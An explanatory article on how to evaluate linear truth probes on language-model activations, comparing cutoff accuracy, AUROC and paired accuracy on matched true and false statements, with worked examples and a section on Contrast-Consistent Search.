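# Scoring linear truth probes on matched true and false statements without a fixed threshold

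## What a truth probe measures and why it needs a cutoff

A linear truth probe is a small classifier that takes a list of numbers from one point in a large language model's computation while the model processes a sentence. It turns them into a single number, which should be higher for true sentences than for false ones. The probe never receives the sentence itself. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

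Researchers build such probes because language models confidently generate false statements, and asking them what they believe does not help much. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model probably answers such a question by producing a reply that accords with its training, without decoding any internal record of its beliefs.

A probe gives each sentence a number, and its user needs a cutoff to turn that number into a label of true or false. A cutoff that suits one collection of sentences may be badly wrong for another. One way to test a probe without a cutoff is to give it a true statement and a matching false one, then check which gets the higher number.

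### How text becomes a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." is about eight tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. Information flows only forwards through the sentence, so the vector at "Paris" can carry information about "city" but not about "France". The numbers in all these vectors are the model's activations.

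One sentence therefore yields a vector for every token at every layer, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which token and layer to use. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where each vector has 4,096 numbers. For each layer, they compared the separation between true and false statements with the spread within each group, and they chose the layer with the highest ratio of separation to spread.

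Most authors take activations from the last token, because only there has the model processed the entire statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) based their choice on an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran a model on two prompts that differed in one city name, which made the final statement true in the first and false in the second. Then they copied activations from the first run into the second, one position at a time, and checked whether the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying activations at the end of the statement and at its closing full stop had that effect, which suggests that the model gathers information about the full statement there.

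Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to using the last token because the probe then relies on the model carrying the signal to the end of the text. "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia". Researchers can instead average over all the tokens, as Reblitz-Richardson (2026) does in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* for probes that detect moral content. Either way, the result is one vector for each piece of text, written x from here on.

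### The probe score and the cutoff

The probe has a vector of its own, w, of the same length as x. This is the probe direction. The probe score is the dot product of the two:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The score is a weighted sum of the activations in x, where the weights in w determine how much each activation counts for or against truth. Geometrically, the score measures how far x lies along the direction w.

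A pro​be classifies a text as true if w·x + b > 0, where b is a constant called the bias. This is equivalent to w·x > −b, so −b is the cutoff. The points that score exactly −b form a hyperplane, a flat surface perpendicular to w. Changing b moves the hyperplane along w without rotating it.

The probe's direction w ranks texts by score, and b sets the cutoff that splits the ranking in two, so a probe can have a good w but a bad b.

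The score has no natural unit, since multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger without changing any verdict. A formula can map the score into the range from 0 to 1, but the result can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the statements that score 0.7 are true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that without calibration a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain about the statement or the probe may be unable to tell true from false at that point. They add that a two-way rule has no category for statements that are neither true nor false. Their test data include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names two invented places, and a probe with a single cutoff must still classify it as true or false.

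### Two ways of finding the direction

Both of the common methods start from a set of statements that people have labelled true or false.

Logistic regression treats the probe as a machine for guessing labels. It converts the score into a number between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and adjusts w and b together until p is as close as possible to 1 on the true statements and to 0 on the false ones, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. Since p passes one half exactly where w·x + b passes zero, the cutoff comes out of the same fitting as the direction.

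The difference-in-means method needs no fitting. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result is a vector w from the average activation for false statements, μ⁻, to the average for true ones, μ⁺, but this doesn't set a cutoff. The obvious cutoff is the midpoint between the two average scores, (w·μ⁺ + w·μ⁻)/2, with b set to minus that number. Marks and Tegmark subtract the dataset's mean from every activation and use no b, which is equivalent when there are equal numbers of true and false statements. Bürger and colleagues instead learn b by running a logistic regression on the scores.

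Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the true statements average (3, 2) while the false ones average (1, 1). Then w = (2, 1). The average true statement scores 2×3 + 1×2 = 8 and the average false one scores 2×1 + 1×1 = 3, so the midpoint cutoff is 5.5.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree about w, and Marks and Tegmark give a reason to prefer the difference of means, which is simpler. Suppose the statements also vary in some feature unrelated to truth, and the direction of this feature in the model is not at right angles to the direction of truth. When a flat surface can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges towards the surface that leaves the widest gap between them, which tilts w away from the truth direction. In the difference of means, the unrelated feature averages out. A tilt does help classify more statements of the same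 kind, so for that purpose Marks and Tegmark add one by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together.

### Why a cutoff fails on new text

The toy cutoff of 5.5 comes from plain statements about cities. Assume every score lies within one point of its group's average, so the cutoff sorts these statements perfectly. Now suppose the same facts are rewritten as quiz questions with answers, and the new format adds (2, 2) to every activation vector. Every score rises by 2×2 + 1×2 = 6. True answers now average 14 and false ones 9, and every score is above 5.5, so the probe classifies every answer as true. With equal numbers of true and false answers, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. But true answers still score five points more than false ones on average, and w still points in the right direction.

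Another format might add (−3, 0), which lowers every score by 6, and the same probe would classify every statement as false. A shift of (1, −2) would leave the scores unchanged, because 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. Only the component of a shift along w affects the scores.

Real text can cause such shifts in many ways. Some datasets in the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* end each item with "The probability of the answer being plausible is". The activations for these items come from the token "is", whereas those for a plain statement come from the full stop. The choice of token can matter a good deal. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from the last word of a statement instead of its punctuation mark, the activations sometimes clustered mainly by that word. Sentences ending in "China", for example, formed their own cluster whether or not they were true.

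Topic has a similar effect. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activations of an ordinary affirmative statement about topic i as

x ≈ μᵢ + τt,

where μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, t is a truth direction common to all topics, and τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. (Negated statements need a further term.) The probe score is then w·μᵢ + τ(w·t). The second part depends on truth. The first depends only on the topic, and a cutoff from one topic has the wrong value of it built in for the next.

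This problem can be fixed, but each fix needs extra data. One can subtract the new topic's average, given a batch of texts on that topic with true and false in known proportion, or fit a new b, given labels for some of the new texts. Neither is possible with only a single statement of unknown truth. How far the best cutoff moves in practice has to be measured, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does for medical questions in different writing styles.

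### Comparing two matched statements

The alternative is to drop the cutoff from the test. Take a true and a false statement about the same fact, as alike as possible in everything else, and ask only whether the true one gets the higher probe score. With x₁ for the true statement and x₂ for the false one, the comparison is

(w·x₁ + b) − (w·x₂ + b) = w·(x₁ − x₂).

Subtracting the false statement's score from the true statement's cancels the constant b and the pair offset, which is the part of the score that both statements share because of their topic, wording or prompt. In the toy example, the average gap is five points in every format, including those where the cutoff failed. The probe's paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher, and guessing would give 50%. *how well do truth probes generalise* uses this kind of comparison to avoid setting thresholds,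 and uses the best available cutoff only for datasets whose statements do not come in groups.

Some matched pairs:

- "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq." and "The city of Baghdad is in China."
- "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one." and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four."
- "Which planet is closest to the Sun? Mercury." and "Which planet is closest to the Sun? Venus."

The city and number pairs follow templates from Marks and Tegmark. For each city they wrote one true and one false sentence, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Otherwise, a sentence ending in "China" might have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the word. The number statements cover every ordered pair of different numbers from a set of 45. That makes 1,980 sentences, which form 990 pairs with the same words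 in a different order. Their Spanish vocabulary set has no such matched pairs because it gives each word either its right translation or a wrong one.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. They paired each question with its correct answer and with one incorrect answer. Strictly speaking, the two versions differ in correctness rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark exclude question-and-answer text from their definition of truth because "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement.

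Matching a true statement with a false one controls only for what the two share. They still differ in words such as "Iraq" and "China", and the true statement is usually also the more probable text. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. A probe that tracked only how probable the text is would therefore score the true statement higher in most of those pairs. Comparing scores within pairs also can't show whether a single statement is true, and if both statements in a pair were false, one would still score higher.

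### True text, the model's representation and the human label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the false sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo" to separate facts about the world from what a model has learned in training. The name Bissau may not have appeared in the model's training data, in which case its activations may contain no information about where the city is. A good probe might then fail on this sentence because the model lacks the fact.

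Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model's internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which the model can tag a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and use the tag to determine what to write next. The tag can be wrong. If a model's training data were full of a popular myth, its activations might mark the myth as true, and a probe that detected this correctly would be scored as wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may capture this kind of internal belief rather than truth itself, which could explain why some of them do poorly on a model's own answers.

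The labels come from people and can be wrong or out of date. TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions, includes "Which countries work more hours than Mexicans?" and marks the possible answers right or wrong. A commenter under *how well do truth probes generalise* complained that the facts could change from year to year. Both ways of finding w learn from such labels, and the post warns that this pushes a probe towards what humans would call correct and away from what the model has represented.

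For statements like "Paris is in France", the fact, the representation and the label nearly always agree, which is why Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements. They acknowledge that their data therefore cannot be used to distinguish truth from widespread belief. Matched pairs have the same problem, because a person still has to decide which statement is true. If that person is wrong, a probe that orders the pair correctly is marked as making an error.

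## Four pairs scored three ways: cutoff accuracy, AUROC and paired accuracy

Take n matched pairs whose labels nobody disputes. Let Tᵢ be the probe score of the true statement in pair i, and Fᵢ the score of its false partner. Three measures of the probe's success use these 2n numbers differently:

Cutoff accuracy = (number of Tᵢ above c + number of Fᵢ not above c) / 2n

AUROC = (number of combinations i, j with Tᵢ > Fⱼ) / n²

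Paired accuracy = (number of pairs i with Tᵢ > Fᵢ) / n

Cutoff accuracy scores each statement separately against a cutoff c. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares every true statement with every false one, whichever pairs they come from. Paired accuracy compares each true statement only with the false one in its pair, which gives n comparisons. In both AUROC and paired accuracy, a tie counts as half a win.

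### Eight scores and three results

Suppose a probe gives these scores to four invented pairs:

| Pair | True statement | False statement | Verdict at cutoff 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | both true |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | both true |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | both false |
| 4 | −4 | −5 | both false |

At a cutoff of 0, the probe gets exactly one statement right in every pair, so its accuracy is 4/8, or 50%. Moving the cutoff can raise accuracy to at most 5/8, or 62.5%, because the scores in descending order (5, 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −4, −5) alternate between true and false statements, starting with a true one. For example, a cutoff of 4.5 gets the highest-scoring true statement and all four false ones right. Three other cutoff positions also get five right.

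For AUROC there are 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons. The true statement that scores 5 is above all four false ones, the next is above three, the next above two and the last above one. The AUROC is therefore 10/16, or 0.625. Paired accuracy is 4/4, or 100%.

AUROC is named for the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of true statements above the cutoff against the share of false statements above it as the cutoff moves down the list. In this example, the curve rises by ¼ at each true statement and moves right by ¼ at each false one. The area under it is ¼ × (¼ + ½ + ¾ + 1) = 0.625, the same number as before.

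AUROC is so much lower than paired accuracy because only 4 of its 16 comparisons are between partners. The true statement wins all 4 of those, but only 6 of the 12 comparisons across pairs. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general rule as

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups),

where λ is the share of true–false comparisons that fall within a group. Here the groups are the pairs, λ is ¼, and the sum is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 0.625. With n matched pairs λ is always 1/n, so in a test of 1,000 pairs the comparisons between partners make up a thousandth of the AUROC. If the pattern in the table continued down to 1,000 pairs, each three points below the last, AUROC would fall to 0.5005 while paired accuracy stayed at 100%.

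Adding the same constant to every score changes neither AUROC nor paired accuracy, and neither does applying an order-preserving function such as the logistic. Pair offsets can change AUROC because they vary from pair to pair. In the table, the pairs are centred on 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5. Adding 3 to both scores in pair 2, 6 to both in pair 3 and 9 to both in pair 4 makes every pair (5, 4). AUROC then rises from 0.625 to 1, and a cutoff of 4.5 classifies all eight statements correctly. Paired accuracy stays the same because the offsets cancel in Tᵢ − Fᵢ.

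### How much damage an offset does

Real scores are noisier than those in the table. A simple model of them is

Tᵢ = mᵢ + d/2 + eᵢ

Fᵢ = mᵢ − d/2 + e′ᵢ

Here mᵢ is the pair offset, d is the average gap between a true statement and its false partner, and eᵢ and e′ᵢ are noise, drawn independently for each statement. We assume the offsets and noise are normally distributed with mean zero, and with standard deviation s for the offsets and σ for the noise. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

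Within a pair, the offset cancels and the difference is d + eᵢ − e′ᵢ. Its mean is d and its variance is 2σ², so

paired accuracy = Φ(d / √(2σ²)).

With d = 2 and σ = 1 this is Φ(1.414), or about 92%.

Between two different pairs, the difference also contains mᵢ − mⱼ, which adds 2s² to the variance. Apart from the one comparison in n that falls within a pair,

AUROC = Φ(d / √(2σ² + 2s²)).

With s = 2 the variance is 10, and AUROC is Φ(0.632), or about 0.74. *HalluTracer* (2026) gives the AUROC of any linear score whose differences are normal as Φ(√(J/2)), where J is the squared gap between the two class means divided by the average of the two class variances. Here J is 4/5, which gives the same AUROC.

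For single statements the best cutoff is 0, halfway between the average scores of true statements (+1) and false ones (−1). Each class has a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²) = √5, so accuracy is Φ(1/√5), or about 67%. If the cutoff is 3 too high, for instance because someone set it on another kind of text, only 19% of the true statements score above it and 96% of the false ones score below it, for an average accuracy of 57%.

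The table keeps the gap at 2 and the noise at 1, and varies only the spread of the offsets.

| Offset s.d. | Paired accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy at best cutoff | Accuracy, cutoff off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.92 | 84% | 51% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.84 | 76% | 54% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.74 | 67% | 57% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.61 | 58% | 57% |

In the top row, which has no offsets, paired accuracy is still eight points above the accuracy of the best cutoff, because comparing two statements is easier than judging one. A single statement lies on average d/2 from the cutoff, with noise σ. Two partners lie on average d apart, twice that distance, but the noise in their difference is only √2 times as large. So of the 25 points between 92% and 67%, about 8 come from the easier task and 17 from the offsets.

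The offsets also make partners' scores rise and fall together. Their correlation, ρ, is s²/(s² + σ²), which is 0.8 when s = 2. If z is the number for which Φ(z) equals the paired accuracy, the two formulas combine into

AUROC = Φ(z√(1 − ρ)).

Someone with a probe's paired accuracy and the correlation between partners can therefore predict its AUROC, as long as the scores are roughly normal.

In the model, every pair has the same average gap. When gaps vary, AUROC can be higher than paired accuracy. The pairs (10, 0), (5, 6) and (7, 8) have a paired accuracy of one third, because the probe orders two of the three wrongly. But true statements score higher than false ones in six of the nine possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.67. The first pair's gap is so wide that its true statement scores above every false statement and its false statement scores below every true one, while the two narrow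 gaps in the wrong direction lower AUROC only a little.

### A scorer that only tells questions apart

AUROC can also be high when a scorer cannot distinguish true from false answers to the same question. Suppose question A has three true answers and one false one, and question B has one true answer and three false ones. A scorer gives 1 to every answer to A and 0 to every answer to B. There are again 16 true–false comparisons. The three true answers to A score above the three false answers to B, giving nine wins. The six comparisons between answers to the same question are ties, and each counts as half a win. The comparison between B's true answer and A's false one is a loss. AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75, although the scorer is at chance within each question.

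*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains a more extreme example. Two questions have ten answers each, of which nine are correct for one question and one is correct for the other, and the same kind of scorer reaches an AUROC of 0.9. Bulut explains that any score that depends only on the question is the same for all of its answers, so every comparison within a question is a tie and the within-question AUROC is exactly ½.

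Researchers have run into this when testing whether a model's activations predict that its own answer will be right, a task close to truth probing. Bulut used 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 attempted solutions from a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A linear probe on the activations at the first four tokens of an attempt had an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled. The same probe scored 0.496, about chance, when attempts were compared only within the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts. A score based only on the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.981. Most of the probe's apparent skill therefore came from telling easy problems from hard ones.

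Other results are more favorable to probes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe ranked ten sampled answers to the same question much better than chance, though its AUROC within questions was below its overall AUROC on every dataset. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found almost the reverse of Bulut's result early in a model's reasoning. Once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, activations added little across questions but still separated a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

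The size of the drop can depend on the data as well as the method. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared several detectors of false answers. On TruthfulQA, one detector, HARP, dropped noticeably more within questions than its rivals. On TyDiQA-GP, however, all three detectors that scored answers individually did about as well within questions as overall. The remaining methods gave one score per question, so they score 50% within questions by construction.

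This trick cannot work for either ranking on a set of matched pairs. Each pair has one true and one false statement, so a score that depends only on the pair gives true and false statements the same set of scores, and AUROC is exactly 0.5. The trick works only when the share of true statements varies between questions.

### What medical statistics has to say about pairs

In a two-alternative forced choice experiment, a person gets two stimuli, one with only noise and the other with noise plus a signal, and has to say which contains the signal. Green and Swets showed in 1966 that the share of correct choices equals the AUROC from an experiment in which the person rates stimuli one at a time. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distributions.

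Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, applied this result to radiology. One reader had rated CT images from 109 patients on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each of the 51 abnormal images with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 comparisons. A comparison scores 1 if the abnormal image has the higher rating, ½ if the ratings tie and 0 if the abnormal image has the lower rating. The scores add up to 2,642, and dividing by 2,958 gives 0.893, which is the area under the ROC curve that joins the reader's points with straight lines.

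AUROC is also the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic, used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The usual form of the statistic, U, is the number of wins without dividing by the number of comparisons. U is 10 in the table of four pairs.

Hanley and McNeil describe AUROC as a way to reconstruct forced choices between randomly paired images from ratings of single images. Paired accuracy also measures forced choices, but between statements matched in advance. When matched statements share an offset, the two success rates differ, and AUROC equals the success rate only for random pairs.

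Medical researchers often match deliberately. To test a blood marker, they may pair each patient who has a disease with a healthy person of the same age and sex. *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2008) found that the analysis must then adjust for the matched characteristics, since unadjusted measures of accuracy can be biased. *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls* (Fan, Pepe and Seymour, 2013) reaches the same conclusion and offers a simpler way to calculate the adjusted ROC curve.

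Pooling can bias measured accuracy in either direction. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a marker that was equally accurate at two medical centres but gave higher readings at one of them, even in healthy people. Pooling the centres overstated the marker's accuracy when 36% of the people at one centre and 83% at the other had the disease, and understated it when the share was 50% at both. Questions A and B have unequal shares of true statements, as in the first case, and the four matched pairs have equal shares, as in the second.

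Their remedy is an adjusted area, the probability that a random person with the disease has a higher marker value than a random healthy person with the same characteristics. If each pair is treated as its own category, this probability is the paired accuracy. Janes and colleagues warn that this number lacks clinical relevance, because doctors don't have to work out which of two people is ill. The same objection applies to a probe meant to check one statement at a time.

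Janes and Pepe show that matching also greatly complicates any estimate of what a marker adds to the characteristics used for matching. With truth probes, the topic alone might help predict whether a statement is true, for example if a model's answers about chemistry were wrong far more often than its answers about geography. Pairing each true statement with a false one on the same topic removes that information, so we can't use the pairs to measure how much a probe would add to it.

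### Ties and the level of chance

A linear probe rarely produces an exact tie, because its scores are long decimals. Ties are more common after rounding or when the score has only a few levels. The logistic formula can also create ties, because a computer may round the probabilities for two large scores to exactly 1, but ranking by w·x avoids this.

How ties are counted can decide a result. A scorer that gives every text the same number has a paired accuracy of 50% if ties count as half and 0% if only strict wins count. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) counts only strict wins in its per-question measure K. Reporting ties separately is the most informative option. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which tests automated marking of medical answers, reports how often the correct answer scored higher, how often the two tied and how often the false answer scored higher.

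Chance also depends on the number of options. When a question has one true answer and k − 1 false ones, and success means that the true answer scores highest, guessing succeeds with probability 1/k, or 25% for the usual four options. If the measure is instead the share of true–false comparisons won, chance is 50% for any k. Either measure is hard to interpret without its chance level. In the normal model above, a probe with 92% paired accuracy, where chance is 50%, would put the true answer first among four in about 82% of questions, where chance is 25%.

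With few pairs, a high score can be luck. Random guessing would order all four pairs in the table correctly one time in 16, on average. For n independent pairs and a paired accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 100 pairs, this is 5 percentage points for a probe at chance and just under 3 for a probe at 92%.

### Keeping partners together

Both statements in a pair should go in the same set when the data is split for training and testing. If "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" is in the training set and "The city of Baghdad is in China" is in the test set, fitting has already raised the first statement's score, so the probe will tend to rank the pair correctly even if it has learned nothing general. This can happen because, with 4,096 numbers per statement and 1,000 training statements, some direction will fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones.

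The same split can make cutoff accuracy look too low. If the probe has partly memorised that sentences about Baghdad are true, it will tend to give the false sentence about Baghdad a high score. All versions of a fact, including paraphrases, should therefore be on the same side of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this by training several probes, each with one share of the questions left out, and scoring every answer with a probe that was not trained on its question.

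Uncertainty estimates also have to account for the pairing. The bootstrap, a common method, draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result. Doing this perhaps a thousand times shows how much the result could vary with the choice of test items. For matched data, each draw should take a whole pair. Janes and colleagues follow the same rule in a study of newborn hearing, where they draw children instead of ears because two ears belong to one child.

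Resampling statements separately can make the interval too narrow or too wide. It is too narrow when partners tend to be right or wrong together, for instance when the model has learned some facts and not others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* resamples whole facts to avoid this error. Large pair offsets make the interval too wide. In the table of four pairs, the cutoff of 0 gets one statement right in every pair, so any resampling of whole pairs gives an accuracy of exactly 50%, whereas resampling the eight statements separately would give a standard error of about 18 points.

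Comparisons from the same question are not independent pieces of evidence. Three true answers and three false ones make nine comparisons, but a single badly scored answer affects three of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of AUROC accounts for this kind of overlap by including the probability that two random abnormal images both rank above the same normal one, and the probability that one abnormal image ranks above two random normal ones. But it treats the normal and abnormal images as separate samples, so it doesn't account for matching between them.

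### Choosing the sign with the test labels

Using a probe direction to score statements requires choosing which end means "true". Training labels determine this for logistic regression and the difference of means. Methods that don't use labels may find a direction along which true and false statements differ without establishing which end is which. Reversing the direction, from w to −w, turns a paired accuracy of 30% into 70% and an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

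If a researcher tries both signs on the test pairs and reports the better one, the result cannot fall below 50%. For a useless direction, the expected paired accuracy on n pairs is then about 0.5 + 0.4/√n instead of 0.5. That is 54% with 100 pairs and 58% with 25. With four pairs, the exact figure is 69%. Trying many layers or directions on the same test pairs and keeping the best inflates the result further.

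Software can introduce this bias without the user noticing. By default, pROC, an R package, compares the medians of the two groups to set the direction of the comparison. Its documentation tells users to set the direction themselves when they resample or randomise data, because the curves will otherwise be biased upwards. According to pROC's *Frequently asked questions*, users who keep the default should expect an average AUROC above 0.5 even with such data.

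Choosing a probe's sign after seeing the results can also hide a failure. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one probe was trained on examples in which the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give. On new examples where the two were opposites, its AUROC for truth averaged 0.006. A researcher who picked the sign afterwards would report 0.994 and call the probe nearly perfect, even though its scores followed the answer the model was supposed to give.

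The remedy is to choose the sign using other pairs before looking at the test results. This takes very few labels if the direction is good. With a paired accuracy of 92%, a single labelled pair gives the wrong sign 8% of the time, and a majority vote over three independent pairs about 2% of the time. The sign must then stay the same for every new dataset, because the test should detect reversals. Choosing the best cutoff on the test data has the same defect as choosing the sign there, so the 62.5% and 67% in the examples above are upper limits that a user without labels for the new text could not count on reaching.

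### What the order of two scores leaves out

Paired accuracy counts (5, 4) and (5, −5) as equal successes because it uses only the sign of Tᵢ − Fᵢ. The scores have no natural unit, so we can tell whether a gap is large only by comparing it with the noise. In the normal model, the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps is d/√(2σ²), which also determines paired accuracy. But once a probe orders every pair in a test correctly, paired accuracy stays at 100% even if the gaps widen.

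The order of two scores also leaves open whether either statement would be classified correctly alone. When the true statement scores higher, no cutoff can get both members wrong, but a badly placed one can still get one of them wrong. When the false statement scores higher, no cutoff can get both right. Leaving ties aside, a paired accuracy of P therefore limits cutoff accuracy on the same pairs to the range

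P/2 ≤ cutoff accuracy ≤ (1 + P)/2.

Cutoff accuracy can be anywhere from 46% to 96% when paired accuracy is 92%, and from 50% to 100% when paired accuracy is 100%. The four pairs in the table have a paired accuracy of 100% and, with the cutoff at 0, a cutoff accuracy of 50%.

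## Contrast-Consistent Search: finding and scoring a probe from yes/no pairs

Logistic regression and the difference of means both need labelled statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to find a probe direction without labels, and the practice of looking for truth in pairs of texts. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of the answers "yes" and "no" to a clear-cut question is true, even if nobody knows which.

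Contrast-Consistent Search was meant for questions where human labels are unreliable. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained for high human ratings may learn to make errors its raters can't detect. The hope was that the model's activations would contain the truth even when its output did not.

### Building and normalising the pairs

CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, which is two texts with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" at the end of a film review. The model processes each text separately, and Burns and colleagues normally take the last layer's activations at the last token.

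The two vectors, x_yes and x_no, differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. To remove the effect of the word, CCS computes the average vector of all the "yes" texts, m_yes, and the average of all the "no" texts, m_no, and subtracts each from its own group:

x_yes − m_yes and x_no − m_no

Both groups then have a mean of zero, so they no longer form two separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but found this less important.

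### The two losses

The probe converts each normalised vector into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic formula, using the same w and b for both texts. This gives p_yes, the supposed probability that the "yes" text is true, and p_no, the same for the "no" text. The loss for one pair is

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, is low only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The consistency loss is still needed, because a probe that gave 0 to everything would have no confidence loss.

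For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one at 0.9 and 0.9 has a loss of 1.45. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss over all pairs. Because the result depends on the random starting values, Burns and colleagues repeat the fitting ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

The confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a probe forced to give the same output for every text would do best at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain this flaw in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and use a symmetric version, which takes the smallest of p_yes, p_no, 1 − p_yes and 1 − p_no.

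### The answer is a comparison of two scores

Both p_yes and 1 − p_no estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". CCS averages them and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5:

½(p_yes + 1 − p_no) > 0.5

Multiplying by two and subtracting one from both sides leaves p_yes > p_no. The logistic formula preserves order and b is the same for both texts, so this is equivalent to

w·(x_yes − m_yes) > w·(x_no − m_no).

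CCS picks the completion with the higher normalised score. If p_yes is 0.9 and p_no is 0.8, the average of p_yes and 1 − p_no is 0.55, so the answer is "yes", although a cutoff of 0.5 applied to each completion separately would classify both as true. CCS accuracy is therefore a paired accuracy on normalised scores. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) defines a probe's truth score explicitly as a comparison, the difference between the two activations along the probe direction.

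Swapping p_yes and p_no leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine the sign of w. Burns and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher accuracy on the test set. With their usual 400 test questions, this raises the expected accuracy of a useless direction to about 52%. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* also uses labels to choose the sign, taking the one with the higher AUROC.

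Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels, though they did not use it in their evaluations. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is false too. The group that the probe assigns to this combined statement is therefore the false one. The method requires the model to handle "and" correctly.

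### The results from 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5, GPT-J and UnifiedQA, on ten datasets of reviews, news topics, story endings and questions. In each dataset, each of the two possible answers was correct for half the examples. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
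| Model's own answer | 62.8% |
| Model's own answer, balanced | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

CCS's accuracy ranged from 61.7% on GPT-J to 82.1% on UnifiedQA. It beat the model's own balanced answers by four points on average but scored more than twelve points below a probe trained with labels. All of these models are now far out of date.

The second row is the fairer comparison for CCS. For that row, Burns and colleagues moved the cutoff on the model's output until half of its answers were yes and half were no, which helps if the correct answers are also evenly split. CCS uses the same information when it subtracts separate averages for the yes and no versions.

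They also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd questions and answers before each prompt, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A similar prefix with correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the activations keep the truth when the output does not.

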